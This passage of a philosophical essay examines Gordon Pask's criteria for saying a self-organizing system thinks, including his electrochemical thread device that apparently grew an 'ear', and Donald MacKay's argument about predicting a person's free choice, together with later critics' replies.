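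Pask later loosened the requirement in *The Natural History of Networks*, where he wrote that a process could activate elements from a large existing stock instead of creating new ones. He therefore accepted that a suitable computer program could be a self-organizing system, and gave Pandemonium as an example. This is a pattern-recognising program by Oliver Selfridge in which many small routines, or "demons", compete. To qualify, the program must be able to take over more storage or copy its demons when it does well. A storage cell in the computer always holds a digit, but the part that digit plays in the program can change. Whether the machine has fixed functions therefore depends on the level at which someone describes it, and a computer can meet the condition even though an engineer can name its components.

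The physical requirement is not enough for thinking either. Pask gave a marsh, a colony of micro-organisms, a research team and a man as examples of self-organizing networks. Any of them may lack parts with fixed functions, and a marsh changes when people drain or dam it. Yet few of us would say that a marsh thinks. Pask distinguishes the marsh from the research team by the way the participant makes predictions.

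### How a trainer predicts

Animal trainers use themselves as a model to predict what an animal will do, because they have no list of variables from which to calculate it. To predict how a dog will react if its reward comes late, a trainer can imagine wanting something, expecting it and not getting it. The trainer's own brain produces the prediction, where a physicist would use equations.

Pask called the relation that makes this possible the E relation. A participant has this relation to a system when they treat it as like a brain, and so come to ascribe concepts to it. The likeness is in how the system behaves during the exchange, so the relation can hold between a person and an elephant, despite their very different bodies, and it might hold between a person and an artefact.

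People rely on the same likeness with one another. At the 1960 paper's presentation, the American computer scientist Allen Newell questioned Pask about the natural historian, and Pask pointed to the conversation they were having. He said that each of them was trying to put an idea across, which depended first of all on "inferring similarity between ourselves". Some of the properties on which people base that inference, such as habituation, can be described exactly, while others, such as attitudes, cannot.

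The 1960 paper also gives a rough mathematical account of how a participant improves their understanding. The participant has names for the states they can recognise and the procedures they can use. They first guess which procedures are equivalent, which states, taken as replies, mean the same thing, and what rule connects the procedures to the replies. A guess is good to the extent that equivalent procedures reliably bring equivalent replies. Pask counted the names that each guess covers in this way, and in his account the participant prefers guesses with higher counts.

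Suppose a trainer recognises four postures and has six procedures, which makes ten names. At first the trainer groups the procedures by what they physically involve, such as food or touch. With this grouping, the trainer can make reliable sense of only two postures and three procedures, a count of five. The trainer then tries grouping the bun with the pat as encouragements, and the tug on the rope with the sharp word as checks. The trainer can now make reliable sense of three postures and five procedures, a count of eight, and so keeps the new grouping.

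"Encouragement" is a mental term, and its use is justified here because it makes more of the exchange predictable. A bun and a pat both count as encouragement because of how the elephant responds to them, not because of any physical similarity.

The search works best if the system changes too. Pask remarked that it is unreliable if the observer keeps changing viewpoint while the network stays the same. If the participant rewards the system whenever their guess works, the system develops so that the guess works more often. Pask distinguished self-organizing systems, which respond to such rewards, from systems that are merely intractable.

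This partly answers the question about the marsh. A person might learn to manage a marsh, but imagining what they would want in its place would help them little. Predictions made that way would be bad, so the E relation would fail. However, this answer concerns whether it is useful to say that the marsh thinks, and it may not settle whether it is true.

### What Pask meant by a concept

For his idea of a concept, Pask drew on experiments about how people learn to sort things into categories, which the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin reported in *A Study of Thinking* (1956). In one series they laid out 81 cards, which differed in the shape, colour and number of their figures and in the number of borders. Each of these four attributes had three possible values, and the cards covered every combination. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "red circles",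 and showed the person one card that fitted it. The person then pointed to other cards, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted the rule.

Some people changed one attribute at a time, a strategy the psychologists called conservative focusing. Suppose the first card has three red circles and two borders. The person picks a card with two red circles and two borders and gets a yes, so the number of figures does not matter. A card with three green circles and two borders gets a no, so colour matters. Three red crosses and two borders also gets a no, so shape matters. Three red circles and one border gets a yes, so the number of borders does not matter, and the person now knows that the rule is "red circles".

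This works because each choice halves the number of possible rules, provided the rule simply requires certain values. Each of the four attributes then either matters or does not, so 16 rules are possible after the first card, counting the empty rule that admits every card. Four choices reduce the number to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Other people gambled by changing several attributes at once, which can be quicker, but they may learn little if the answer is no.

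These experiments suited Pask because they treated a concept as something a person develops through a series of actions, by coming to treat some differences as relevant and ignore others. The experimenter can follow this development in the person's choices, without looking inside the person or relying on the person's own definition of the concept. Pask was looking for a physical process that an observer could understand in the same way.

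Bruner and his colleagues printed the cards for their experiments, so they knew all four attributes in advance, and the person only had to find out which ones counted. In Pask's terms, everything happened within a single reference frame. A system that forms concepts in his stronger sense would also have to arrive at attributes that nobody had put on the cards. An observer could not score its choices against a prepared list, and might have to join in to discover what it was sorting by.

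### Does successful training show that the animal has concepts?

If a trainer treats an elephant as if it had a concept of being encouraged, and the training goes well, this does not necessarily show that the elephant has the concept.

The case of Clever Hans is a warning that even a close and sincere participant can be mistaken. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten taught this horse to answer sums by tapping a hoof, and believed that it could calculate. He was an ideal participant by Pask's standards, because he had spent years working closely with an animal that responded and learned. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse and found that it failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of its sight. Hans had been watching for tiny head and body movements that people made without noticing when the taps reached the right number.

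Von Osten predicted the horse's behaviour by using himself as the model, and his predictions came true because his own body gave the horse the answers. A participant cannot easily notice this kind of mistake, because their own contribution causes it. Glanville quotes a remark from Pask's 1961 book that the observer who converses with a system "fashions the system in his own image". Pask was explaining how understanding comes about, but the remark describes von Osten's error equally well.

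Pask also reported that an adaptive teaching machine, a device that adjusts its lessons to the pupil, could replace the human trainer and train a self-organizing system. He described the teaching machine as having a definite, limited capacity. The teaching machine presumably did not imagine itself in the system's position or ascribe concepts to it. If training can succeed without anyone ascribing concepts to the system, successful training is not by itself evidence that such ascriptions are true.

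Pask's own distinction between two kinds of knowledge supports the same conclusion. He warned readers not to confuse the trainer's rules with truths about the system. Taken strictly, this makes "the elephant feels encouraged" a rule for getting on with elephants. We could learn from such rules when mental words are useful, but not when they are true.

A better reply, which Pask did not set out, is that Clever Hans shows which evidence to look for. Von Osten's description of the horse worked in one narrow setting and failed when the questioner changed. A person who ascribes a concept predicts much more than the success of one routine. If an elephant really treats buns and pats as encouragement, then a new kind of encouragement should also work, a new trainer should be able to use it, and the elephant should behave differently if the same bun is a bribe to stay lying down. If the ascription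 holds through many such changes, there is reason to think it describes the animal and not only the trainer's habits. Pfungst's results support this reading, since they also showed that Hans did have a remarkable ability to discriminate small human movements.

The reply creates a difficulty for Pask because varying one condition while holding the others steady is the method of an external observer. Participation may lead people to the idea that an animal has a concept, but checking that idea seems to require a less involved observer.

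### The objection from ignorance

A more general difficulty is that condition eight requires the observer to be unable to settle which functions are relevant. If this inability is part of what makes it right to say that a system thinks, then a system thinks only as long as we do not understand it well, and people would stop thinking once neuroscience explained how they think. The same system would also count as thinking for a beginner but not for an expert. This seems absurd, because a person does not lose their beliefs when someone else learns more about their brain.

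Pask faced a version of this objection and conceded much of it. He wrote that the difference between the specialized observer and the natural historian would disappear if observers could know everything about a network. He told Newell that the distinction exists only because observers "are not almighty". An almighty observer could describe the system's state unambiguously and divide the system into parts with definite functions. Pask called the natural historian's approach a valid compromise.

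Pask's defence was that no such observer exists. Only someone who could know everything would have access to the complete state of a network, and he regarded that person as unreal for the purposes of the discussion. Real observers can distinguish only a limited number of states, and must decide what to measure before they know what matters. On this view, observers of complicated systems will always need to take part in them.

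The defence explains why people will go on using the mental vocabulary, but it is less successful in explaining why they would be right to. The objection was that thinking should depend on the system, but the defence rests on a fact about human beings, that they will never be almighty. The limits on what observers know also change. An observer can know enough about one particular network without knowing everything, and Pask had himself granted that the region of "truth" may extend.

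In the discussion after his paper, Pask added that anyone can convert a self-organizing mechanism into an equivalent model with well-defined parts, but only if they accept an indefinitely large number of them. The model has to keep growing because of how the system develops, however much the observer knows. This only partly answers the objection, since someone who knew the rules of growth and everything that acted on the system could still work out which parts would come next.

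Glanville draws a more radical conclusion from Pask and from Ashby's point that a black box and its investigator act on each other. Glanville infers that the behaviour belongs to both together, and that the mechanism the investigator places in the box is an invention that "can never be a truth". If so, better science would not replace a convenient fiction with the facts, because it would be another invention. But the conclusion applies to clocks and kettles as much as to people, so it cannot help anyone decide which of them think.

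Pask's example of individuality suggests a better answer, although he did not use it for this purpose. Marking members with chemicals and separating them with fibres are different mechanisms that do the same job, which the natural historian notices but the specialized observer misses. An almighty observer who saw every molecule would know both mechanisms completely, and it would still be true that they do the same job. Listing the molecules without noting this would overlook something about the system. If having a concept similarly consists in treating certain differences as relevant through many changes of mechanism, then concepts would survive complete physical knowledge, and the observer could use that knowledge to confirm them.

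This reconstruction comes close to MacKay's view that a complete description in one language does not rule out a description in another. It also changes the role of Pask's conditions. A system's being badly specified would explain why we have to discover its concepts by interacting with it, but would no longer be part of what makes it true that the system has concepts. A machine that its makers understood perfectly could then have concepts too.

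Pask's account of training gives an independent reason to make this change. In one case he described, the trainer's rewards gradually simplify the system until an observer can describe it in a single reference frame that nobody could have named at the start. The system, he wrote, will then "have been trained not to be a self-organizing system". It has learned its task, but it no longer meets the requirement that its parts lack fixed functions. If that requirement were necessary for having concepts, an animal would lose a concept as soon as it mastered it.

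One could defend the requirement by restricting it to one use of "thinks". A learner driver thinks about changing gear, and an experienced driver does it without thinking, so it makes some sense to say that thought ends when a skill becomes fixed. But the defence does not extend to "knows" and "believes", because the experienced driver still knows what the gears are for and still believes that third is too high for a steep hill.

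## Pask's device that grew metal threads

Pask wanted a material whose parts have no fixed function, and his 1958 paper described one. He put a solution of ferrous sulphate, an iron salt, in a dish. He then inserted small platinum electrodes and connected them to a power supply that could deliver only a limited current. When the current flowed, threads of iron grew through the liquid.

Pask had been looking for such a material with Stafford Beer, a cybernetician who had persuaded United Steel to set up a research group in Sheffield. Beer ruled out electronics, because an engineer has to design an electronic system in detail, and tried living things instead. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, by Bird and Di Paolo, describes how Beer fed iron filings to water fleas to influence them with magnets, but the uneaten filings disrupted the colony. He also kept millions of single-celled *Euglena*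 in a tank and tried to steer them with light, but they had "a distressing tendency to lie doggo". He first succeeded with the metal threads, during a visit to Pask.

### How the threads grow

The iron in the solution consists of ions, which are atoms that carry an electric charge. At the more negative electrodes, the ions turn into solid metal, which builds up into a thread along the path where most current flows. Iron conducts much better than the solution, so a thread takes a larger share of the current, which helps it keep growing. But the solution is acidic, so a thread that carries no current tends to dissolve.

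A growing thread puts out thin branches in many directions. Most dissolve, and the one on the path of greatest current survives. Neighbouring threads and the remains of older ones alter the flow of current, so whether a branch survives depends on what else is in the dish.

Threads compete because the current is limited. Suppose two threads connect the same pair of electrodes, and the first has half the resistance of the second. The first will carry two thirds of the current. If the supply delivers 9 units, the first thread gets 6 and the second gets 3. If a thread needs 4 units to keep from dissolving in the acid, the second dissolves, and the first then carries all 9. With a supply of 15 units, the threads would get 10 and 5, and both would last.

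An experimenter can therefore reward the device by raising the limit on the current. This allows more growth but does not specify where the new threads should go or what they should do.

A piece of iron in the dish may act as a wire, become one arm of a fork, and later return to the solution. Nobody assigned it these roles in advance. Pask contrasted this with a computer, which people assemble from known components, and called the contents of his dish "building material".

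Beside the dish, Pask showed a network of heat-sensitive resistors. Current warms a resistor, and in the common type the resistance falls as the temperature rises, so a path that has carried current then carries more. Such a network can also change with use, and it keeps a trace of its recent past until it cools. But each resistor stays where someone connected it, so an observer who knows the wiring can describe the network's condition with a fixed list of one temperature per resistor. In the dish, new threads appear and old ones vanish, so a complete list of threads may be wrong a few hours later.

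Both systems adapt to what someone does to them, although only the dish lacks parts with fixed functions. This suggests that learning does not require the absence of fixed functions. The dish can also form a connection that its maker did not provide.

### Forks, contests and repairs

A thread usually follows the path of greatest current, but when two paths carry about equal current, it may fork and grow along both. The flow of current explains the fork, so we don't need to call the thread undecided, even if we are tempted to.

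When two structures draw on the same limited supply, one may grow while the other dissolves, as in the example of 9 units. Several neighbouring unstable structures may instead merge into one that lasts.

Pask had already placed barriers in the dish, and the threads had grown over them. One night in 1956 or 1957, he and Beer cut pieces out of some threads to see what would happen, then turned the current on again. The gap in a cut thread moved along it from one electrode towards the other and eventually disappeared, presumably because metal was forming on one side of the gap and dissolving on the other.

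The device also shows a simple form of memory. If the experimenter changes how the current is distributed among the electrodes, a new network of threads slowly replaces the old one. If the experimenter then restores the original distribution, the threads tend to regrow in their original pattern. The longer the first network was stable, the more slowly it breaks down and the more quickly it regrows.

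Ashby's account of memory fits this case well, because someone who could see every surviving stub of iron might not need to mention the past.

These demonstrations show that the device responds to people's actions and that those actions have lasting effects on it. These are two of the things Pask required before a participant could say that a system thinks. But the demonstrations can all be described without mental terms, since a river also divides, merges with other rivers and flows round obstacles.

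### Two observers of the same device

Pask used the device to compare two kinds of observer. One may take readings at many points without disturbing the threads. The other may take readings at far fewer points, and doing so draws current, which changes how the threads grow.

Glanville (2001), in *And he was magic*, notes that early cyberneticians treated the energy needed to send a signal back as too small to matter. That assumption is reasonable for a thermostat, but it fails for threads that survive only while they carry current, because a measurement that takes some of the current can determine whether a thread grows or decays.

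Pask held that an observer can enter into the E relation with the device, and so ascribe concepts to it, only by interacting with it, and that just watching is not enough, even with many more readings. Like an animal trainer, the interacting observer can also make the device more predictable by supplying more current when it does what they expected.

Interacting with the device also has a more ordinary advantage. If two threads always thicken at the same time, a person who only watches may be unable to tell whether one feeds the other or both depend on a third. An observer who interacts can draw current from one and see what happens to the other. Scientists run experiments like this on rocks and gases without coming to regard them as like brains, so an observer may learn more by interacting without having any reason to use mental words.

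To separate these effects, someone would have to give several people in each position the same task, such as predicting where the next thread will form, and compare their scores. A third group would also help if its members drew the same current as the interacting observers had, but on a schedule they could not change. If they predicted equally well, responding to the device would add nothing beyond disturbing it. Without such scores, the comparison explains Pask's argument clearly but gives it little support.

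### A mechanism in the observer's place

Pask then replaced the human observer with a mechanism that followed the trial-making design of MacKay's artefact. The mechanism can draw current at one point in the dish, register the result, and become more or less likely to do the same again. The current it draws also changes how the threads grow, so the two systems adapt to each other.

If this works, a participant need not be a person. But the mechanism, like Pask's adaptive teaching machine, might succeed without ascribing any concepts.

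SAKI, the "self-adaptive keyboard instructor" that Pask sold commercially, shows how little a participant may need. It trained people to operate a punch that recorded data as holes in cards. It displayed a character, and a light showed the learner which key to press. Each item in the exercise had a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The faster the learner responded correctly, the more charge it held. The charge set how long the learner had to respond next time and how bright the light would be. As the learner improved on an item, its light faded and the time grew shorter. If the learner began to make mistakes, the light came back.

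SAKI was a participant in Pask's sense, because it and the learner changed each other. Bird and Di Paolo say that it built a model of the learner, but the model was a set of charges in components with fixed functions. Beer, who tried the machine, knew about the components and still wrote, "Your teacher notes your fresh mistakes." His sentence is a useful description of what SAKI did, but it does not show that SAKI believed anything about the learner. Under Pask's theory, SAKI would have to do something like that before it could be said to ascribe concepts.

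One could reply that the mechanism at the dish does ascribe something to the threads. If it comes to respond in the same way to several different patterns of growth, it treats them as equivalent, much as the elephant trainer learned to treat a bun and a pat. On this view, ascribing a concept to a system means organising one's dealings with it in a certain way, which a mechanism can do.

The reply creates a difficulty for Pask. "The mechanism ascribes a concept to the threads" also describes an artefact in mental terms, so we can ask what makes it true. If it is true because another participant has dealt with the mechanism, we can ask the same question about that participant. The series then either never ends or stops at someone, presumably a person, whose ability to ascribe concepts we accept without such support. If the statement can be true without another participant, then a system can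 have a mental state even though nobody has dealt with it as a participant, and Pask's second group of conditions is not necessary for such statements to be true.

### The device that grew an "ear"

On the night they cut the threads, Beer and Pask were discussing what Ashby called ultrastability, a system's ability to reorganise itself until it is stable again, even after a disturbance its designer had not foreseen. Cutting a thread seemed too easy a test of this, so Pask suggested seeing whether the device could learn to respond to sound. It had no part for detecting sound, but sound waves could in principle affect a liquid.

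Pask and Beer lowered a microphone from an upstairs window into Baker Street, London, to pick up the dawn traffic, and arranged to increase the current when the device responded. Beer leaned out while Pask watched the dish. "It's growing an ear," Pask said.

Beer published this recollection in 2001, more than forty years later, and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the device. How the microphone was connected to the dish matters just as much. If its signal went straight to the electrodes, the microphone acted as the ear, and the threads were responding to electric current, as they always had. If the sound reached the liquid as vibration, the threads themselves had become sensitive to something new. Pask's remark about sound waves suggests that he had vibration in mind.

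Pask's better-known result came later, when he trained a device in about half a day to tell a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. He also grew one device that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity.

Pask gave those frequencies in the discussion after *The Natural History of Networks*, where he told his listeners that he could offer only a qualitative statement. They do not appear in the appendix to his 1958 paper. He added that the "ear" looked rather like an ear, because it was a gap in the threads containing small fibres that resonated with the tone. The resonance is a plausible mechanism, but Pask did not say how often the device responded correctly, or how often an untrained one would have done so.

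The threads might also have responded to electrical interference from the apparatus that made the tones, and not to the sound. Mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 cycles per second, and equipment that runs on it often hums at 100, the same frequencies as the tones. Pask could have checked this by using other frequencies, such as 70 and 130, or by running the apparatus with its loudspeaker disconnected.

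Bird and colleagues confirmed the simpler part of the story by growing a copper thread on filter paper soaked in copper sulphate and sulphuric acid. The thread grew from an electrode in the centre towards a ring around it. They did not report growing an ear. Others have repeated the story with changes. *Gordon Pask's Conversation Theory and Interaction of Actors Theory* (Tilak, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes copper wires in the solution that developed the ear, whereas Bird and Di Paolo describe iron threads and platinum electrodes. The 2024 paper also describes the dish and the heat-sensitive resistors as if they were one apparatus.

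There is good evidence that such threads grow, compete and leave traces of earlier patterns, and vibration plausibly affects them too. But the claim that Pask trained them to tell two sounds apart rests on brief statements by Pask and on a friend's memory of an earlier night.

### New words or new letters

Peter Cariani, who worked on the physiology of hearing, explained that the ear would matter, if Pask did grow it, because a device's sensors determine which distinctions it can make about the world (Cariani, 1998). A robot with only light sensors may learn any number of ways to combine their readings, but none will let it detect sound.

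Cariani therefore classified devices by what they can change. The simplest always respond in the same way. Others learn new connections between their sensors and their actions, but keep the same sensors. A third kind can build new sensors or means of acting. Bird and colleagues compare the sensors' basic readings to letters of the alphabet. Most learning machines make new words from the letters they have, whereas Pask's device would have added a letter. Cariani said devices gain "epistemic autonomy" as they come to choose which features they can detect.

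This makes the idea of an underspecified system more exact. Suppose an observer lists everything relevant to the dish before training, including the voltage at each electrode and the position of each thread. The list omits street noise, which doesn't matter at that stage. After training, a prediction that ignores the noise will fail. The original list was correct when the observer made it, but the device's growth changed what was relevant to the device.

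A much better documented case shows that an artefact can acquire a sensor that nobody designed. Paul Layzell built a circuit board with about 1,500 switches that a computer could set to connect transistors in different ways. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical signal, without the capacitors that normally control its timing. A program tried many circuits, kept the more successful ones and varied them. Because a network of transistors is unlikely to oscillate by chance, Layzell also rewarded circuits for producing a strong signal, even if it was only noise.

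Ten of the twenty runs produced a successful oscillator. Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, and the researchers found that they were amplifying radio signals from computers in the same laboratory, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

Bird and colleagues see the same cause in both cases. Layzell and Pask did not limit the parts to the functions an engineer would normally give them, and the parts were sensitive to many outside influences. The radio makes Pask's result more believable, but it also shows why he needed better checks, since Layzell's circuits scored highly by detecting something other than what the experimenter had in mind.

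The radio also suggests that such a system can remain novel after people understand it. The researchers did not know at first that radio waves were relevant. They explained the circuit by measuring it and using an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. It was still a receiver that nobody had designed, because its novelty depended on its history and construction, which their understanding did not change.

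Neither device gives us much reason to say that it thinks. Pask decided that the threads should respond to sound and supplied more current when they did, so they developed a way to meet a goal he had chosen. Beer went further and described the ear as helping the device to survive, since threads without current dissolve. But survival here means only that some iron stays solid. To say that the device wants to survive, we would need some reason to think that staying solid is its own goal and not just the outcome Beer and Pask were watching for.

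## A person who is told what their brain will do next

A state description may also be incomplete when chance plays no part and no variables are missing. Suppose a scientist knows everything about someone's brain and tells that person what they are about to do. Hearing this changes the brain, so the description may no longer fit. Donald MacKay built an argument on this in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, which he presented at a philosophy congress in 1958 and expanded for the journal *Mind* in 1960.

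The idea came from a thought experiment. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) quotes MacKay's memories of the Ratio Club, a small group of scientists, including Turing, who met at a London hospital to discuss how the brain works. At one meeting, probably in 1952, MacKay imagined being able to look at any part of his own working brain. Other people could see some states of his visual system that he never could, because his looking at them would disturb them. He could get around this by having someone describe those states to him. But anyone who accepts a description gains a new belief, and MacKay assumed that a person's beliefs are part of their brain state. A description of those beliefs could therefore go out of date as soon as the person accepted it.

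### The argument MacKay set out to refute

MacKay wanted to rebut what he called the "stock argument" against free choice, which Norman sets out in steps. Physical causes wholly determine what happens in my brain, and my decisions can be worked out from what happens there. A fully informed observer could therefore know my choice before I made it. So my impression of choosing freely is an illusion, which I have only because I do not know the facts.

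Many defenders of free choice deny that physical causes determine everything in the brain, and point to the unpredictability of very small particles. MacKay accepted for the sake of argument that they do. He thought it unwise to rest human responsibility on something physics could not explain, and said that a physically reliable brain leaves its owner with less excuse. He rejected only the last step of the argument, from what the observer knows to what the person choosing ought to believe.

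In MacKay's terms, a statement has an "unconditional claim" to someone's assent if that person would be correct to believe it and mistaken to disbelieve it. An accurate statement of when the sun will set tonight has such a claim on everyone, because the sun will set then whatever anyone thinks. MacKay argued that no complete description of a person's present or immediately future brain state has an unconditional claim to that person's assent, although it may have one to the assent of an observer who keeps it secret. He used "logical indeterminacy" to mean that, until the person decides, there is no account of the outcome that they would be bound to accept.

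### Three people choosing between a bus and a train

Suppose a person is choosing between two options. Let p be a prediction of their choice, and let f(p) be what they do if they believe p. The prediction stays correct when they believe it only if f(p) = p. Nora does the opposite of any prediction she believes, Yusuf does what the prediction says he will do, and Ivan makes the same choice whatever the prediction.

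| | On believing "bus" | On believing "train" | Predictions that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | takes the train | takes the bus | none |
| Yusuf | takes the bus | takes the train | both |
| Ivan | takes the bus | takes the bus | "bus" |

The only other possible pattern is to take the train in either case, and someone who does that is like Ivan in every way that matters here.

Suppose all three would take the bus if they heard nothing. The scientist knows this, writes "bus" on three slips of paper and seals them in envelopes. As long as she keeps quiet, all three slips will be correct.

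She cannot tell Nora anything that will stay correct. The scientist is not ignorant, since she knows that saying "bus" will send Nora to the train and saying "train" will send her to the bus. But f(p) = p has no solution for Nora. (It would be odd for Nora to believe firmly that she will take the bus and then take the train. Strictly, she accepts that the prediction is the scientist's honest forecast, and acts against it.)

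Yusuf would be correct to believe "bus", but he could also disbelieve it without being mistaken, because he would then expect to take the train and would take it. The scientist's evidence does not determine which he should believe. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, discusses later accounts that similarly treat decisions as beliefs a person may justifiably form without being constrained by the evidence.

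Ivan would be correct to believe the prediction "bus" and mistaken to disbelieve it, so it passes MacKay's test. Coghill gives a similar example from his own life. Someone who looked at his brain before a hotel breakfast could predict that he would have a full English without beans, and he would believe the prediction and still leave out the beans. So people can sometimes know and accept a correct prediction of what they will do. Ivan also does not seem less free than Nora merely because he likes the bus and she likes to defy forecasts.

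### The description that includes the belief

Ivan will take the bus either way, but the scientist cannot give him a full description of his brain that he would be bound to accept. A full description must include whether he believes the description itself. If she plans to keep it secret, it must record that he does not believe it, and that entry becomes false if he reads it and believes it. If she instead writes a version for him to read, recording that he does believe it, that version is false unless he believes it.

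| | If Ivan believes it | If Ivan does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret version | false | true |
| Version written for Ivan | true | false |

To have an unconditional claim to Ivan's assent, a version would have to be true in both columns.

Most descriptions of the body do not have this problem. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay compared three parts of the brain. Reading about the part that controls metabolism does not change that part. Reading about the part that controls breathing may be exciting enough to change the breathing rate, but the scientist can allow for this. Suppose, for illustration, that a man who reads that he will take p breaths a minute then takes 12 + p/4. If the scientist writes 15, he takes 15.75. If she writes 15.75 instead, he takes about 15.94. Further corrections bring the figure closer to 16, which is the one prediction that remains correct after he reads it.

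MacKay said the scientist could not possibly make such an allowance for the part of the brain waiting to receive the description. This is too strong, since the version written for Ivan does allow for his believing it. Coghill reports that MacKay elsewhere accepted that a person would be correct to believe such an adjusted description. MacKay then relied on the weaker claim that the person would not be mistaken to disbelieve it.

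### Whether the secret prediction is true

C. J. F. Williams replied to MacKay in the journal *Analysis* in October 1960. He agreed that people cannot correctly believe the secret prediction about themselves, but denied that this affects its truth. Tom, for example, cannot believe the statement "Tom is mistaken in thinking that the shop is open" without contradicting himself, yet it may be true. Williams held that a statement that is true for anybody is true for everybody, even those who cannot express it.

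MacKay accepted this principle and used it in reverse, arguing that a statement that is untrue for one person cannot be true for everybody. He proposed calling the secret prediction "valid" for isolated observers and keeping "true" for statements that anyone would be right to believe. He also distinguished the two cases, because Tom can find out that the shop is shut and agree that he was mistaken, but Nora has made no mistake to correct.

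Williams answered that MacKay had confused a logical obstacle with a causal one. The statement "Nora will take the bus, provided she does not hear of this" is not contradictory. Nora cannot use it to predict her choice once she has heard it, but only because hearing it changed her brain. The next day she can open the envelope and agree that she would have taken the bus if nobody had told her.

Williams's argument about truth is stronger than MacKay's. If Nora hears nothing about the prediction on the slip in the envelope, the predicted events happen. Reading the slip earlier would have changed the outcome, but that seems a poor reason to deny that the prediction is true. MacKay's conclusion about descriptions, however, does not depend on how we use the word "true". There is still no complete description of Nora's state that she would be bound to accept, whether the obstacle is logical or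 causal.

The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins agreed with MacKay that free choices are not determined, but he disliked the idea that a statement could be true for one person and not for another. In 1971, he proposed including the condition in the prediction itself. Everyone, including Nora, can then believe that she will take the bus if she does not hear the prediction and nothing else interferes.

MacKay objected that this hides the difference between Nora and the observers. They know that she will hear nothing, so they can drop the condition and expect her to take the bus. He wrote that however many conditions anyone adds, the person still has to settle the outcome by making up their mind. But he admitted that the person has no reason to deny that distant observers have a correct prediction. People who thought they could falsify those observers' "secret expectations" would be deluding themselves,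 so Nora can defy only the predictions she hears.

Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, finds Watkins convincing and concludes that a person making a decision is simply ignorant of its outcome. He thinks this ignorance is enough to explain why people see several possibilities open to them while they deliberate. MacKay had rejected the word "ignorant" because, in his view, the evidence does not exist for the person choosing. Fink's word seems fair, provided we add that this ignorance is unusual because we can't cure it by telling Nora the facts, since telling her changes them.

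Coghill finds a different fault in MacKay's reasoning. Suppose that anyone in brain state B necessarily takes the bus. It does not follow that Nora will necessarily take the bus, because she may not be in state B. She can accept the general rule and still know that hearing the prediction has taken her out of that state. Coghill rebuilds the argument by comparing a person who hears nothing with one who hears the prediction, and concludes that either choice is possible for the second. This conclusion is too strong. If physical causes determine everything in the brain, then the state Nora enters on hearing the prediction also leads to only one choice, so a new prediction applies to her in place of the old one.

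### Predictions that allow for their own effect

William Hasker argued in 1978 that the scientist could allow for the effect of telling someone a prediction. She would work out how the person would respond to a first prediction, correct the prediction accordingly, and repeat this until the corrections were too small to matter, as she did with the breathing rate. Fink likewise suspects that a powerful enough method could find predictions that include their own effects.

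The method can work only if some prediction remains correct after the person hears it. When a response varies smoothly with the predicted number and stays within fixed limits, there is always at least one number that matches the response it produces. But a choice between a bus and a train does not vary smoothly. For Nora, the corrections would alternate between "bus" and "train" for ever, however much computing power was available.

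Hasker also argued that if the scientist has correctly calculated that Ivan will believe the version written for him, then Ivan cannot disbelieve it. On Hasker's view, Ivan's disbelief is possible only in the sense that he might turn into a toad. MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what a person is able to believe with what they are rationally obliged to believe. Even if Ivan could not help believing his version, MacKay argued, he would not have been wrong to disbelieve it, because it would then have been false.

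Hasker answered that, by this standard, no prediction could ever count against anyone's freedom. The lack of such a prediction is then a trivial truth of logic, so it cannot show that people are free. Coghill doubts that MacKay fully understood how serious this criticism was. It is a strong objection to MacKay's account of freedom, which would count people as free even if someone had arranged all their beliefs and actions in advance. It does not undermine his conclusion about descriptions, since a limit on what anyone can correctly tell Ivan is still a limit if it follows from logic alone.

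### Does this distinguish people from other mechanisms?

MacKay thought that it did. In *Man as a Mechanism*, he said that the need for two viewpoints "distinguishes man as a mechanism from all other mechanisms that we know". Yet a very simple device can behave as Nora does. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael points out that it is not difficult to show that a device designed to act against any revealed prediction is physically possible. For example, someone could label the two positions of a lamp's switch "the lamp will be on" and "the lamp will be off", and wire the switch so that each position makes its own label false.

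An equally simple device, an electronic store that holds three binary digits, can imitate the version written for Ivan. If someone enters 101, then 101 correctly describes what the store holds. Each of the eight possible entries is correct only if the store contains it, just as Ivan's version is correct only if he believes it.

After MacKay's talk, C. W. Hume asked whether the same situation could arise in a computer program. MacKay replied that its logical aspects could, but that a computer handles only "symbolic tokens of beliefs", so the question of their truth for the computer does not arise. In his view, only persons have beliefs, not brains or computers. This reply excludes the lamp and the store, but it means we have to know whether an artefact has beliefs before we can apply the argument to it, so the argument cannot help us find out.

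Syrakos (2024) makes a related criticism in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*. He argues that puzzles about defying predictions tacitly assume a mind for which a signal counts as a prediction, and that they disappear when we describe everything in physical terms. The lamp, for example, is contrary only because of how people read its labels. If someone swaps the two labels, every prediction made with the switch comes true, although the wiring is the same.

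Nora's contrariness does not depend on a label in this way. She would defy the forecast whether she heard it, read it or received it in another language she knew. If the scientist told her that "bus" would now mean "train", she would change her response to match. This is some evidence that she understands what the scientist tells her, but it comes from how she deals with many forms of the same message, not from the fact that a description of her can go out of date.

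Something can also think even if it can't be told what state it is in. Nobody can tell a horse what state its brain is in, so no description of the horse becomes false because the horse believes it, but the horse may still want food.

### When the observer knows every variable

MacKay's scientist knows which variables matter, has measured them and knows the laws that govern them, whereas Pask's observer of a badly specified system does not know what to measure. The scientist's description of Nora is complete as long as she does not tell Nora about it.

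The two difficulties also have different remedies. Keeping a forecast secret would not help someone forecasting the price of bread who has not thought of measuring rumours of war, and the scientist could discover another variable without gaining a forecast that would stay correct once Nora heard it. Either difficulty can also occur without the other. We can specify the contrary lamp completely, although it makes every prediction made with its switch false. Pask's metal threads were much harder to specify, but they could not understand a description of themselves.

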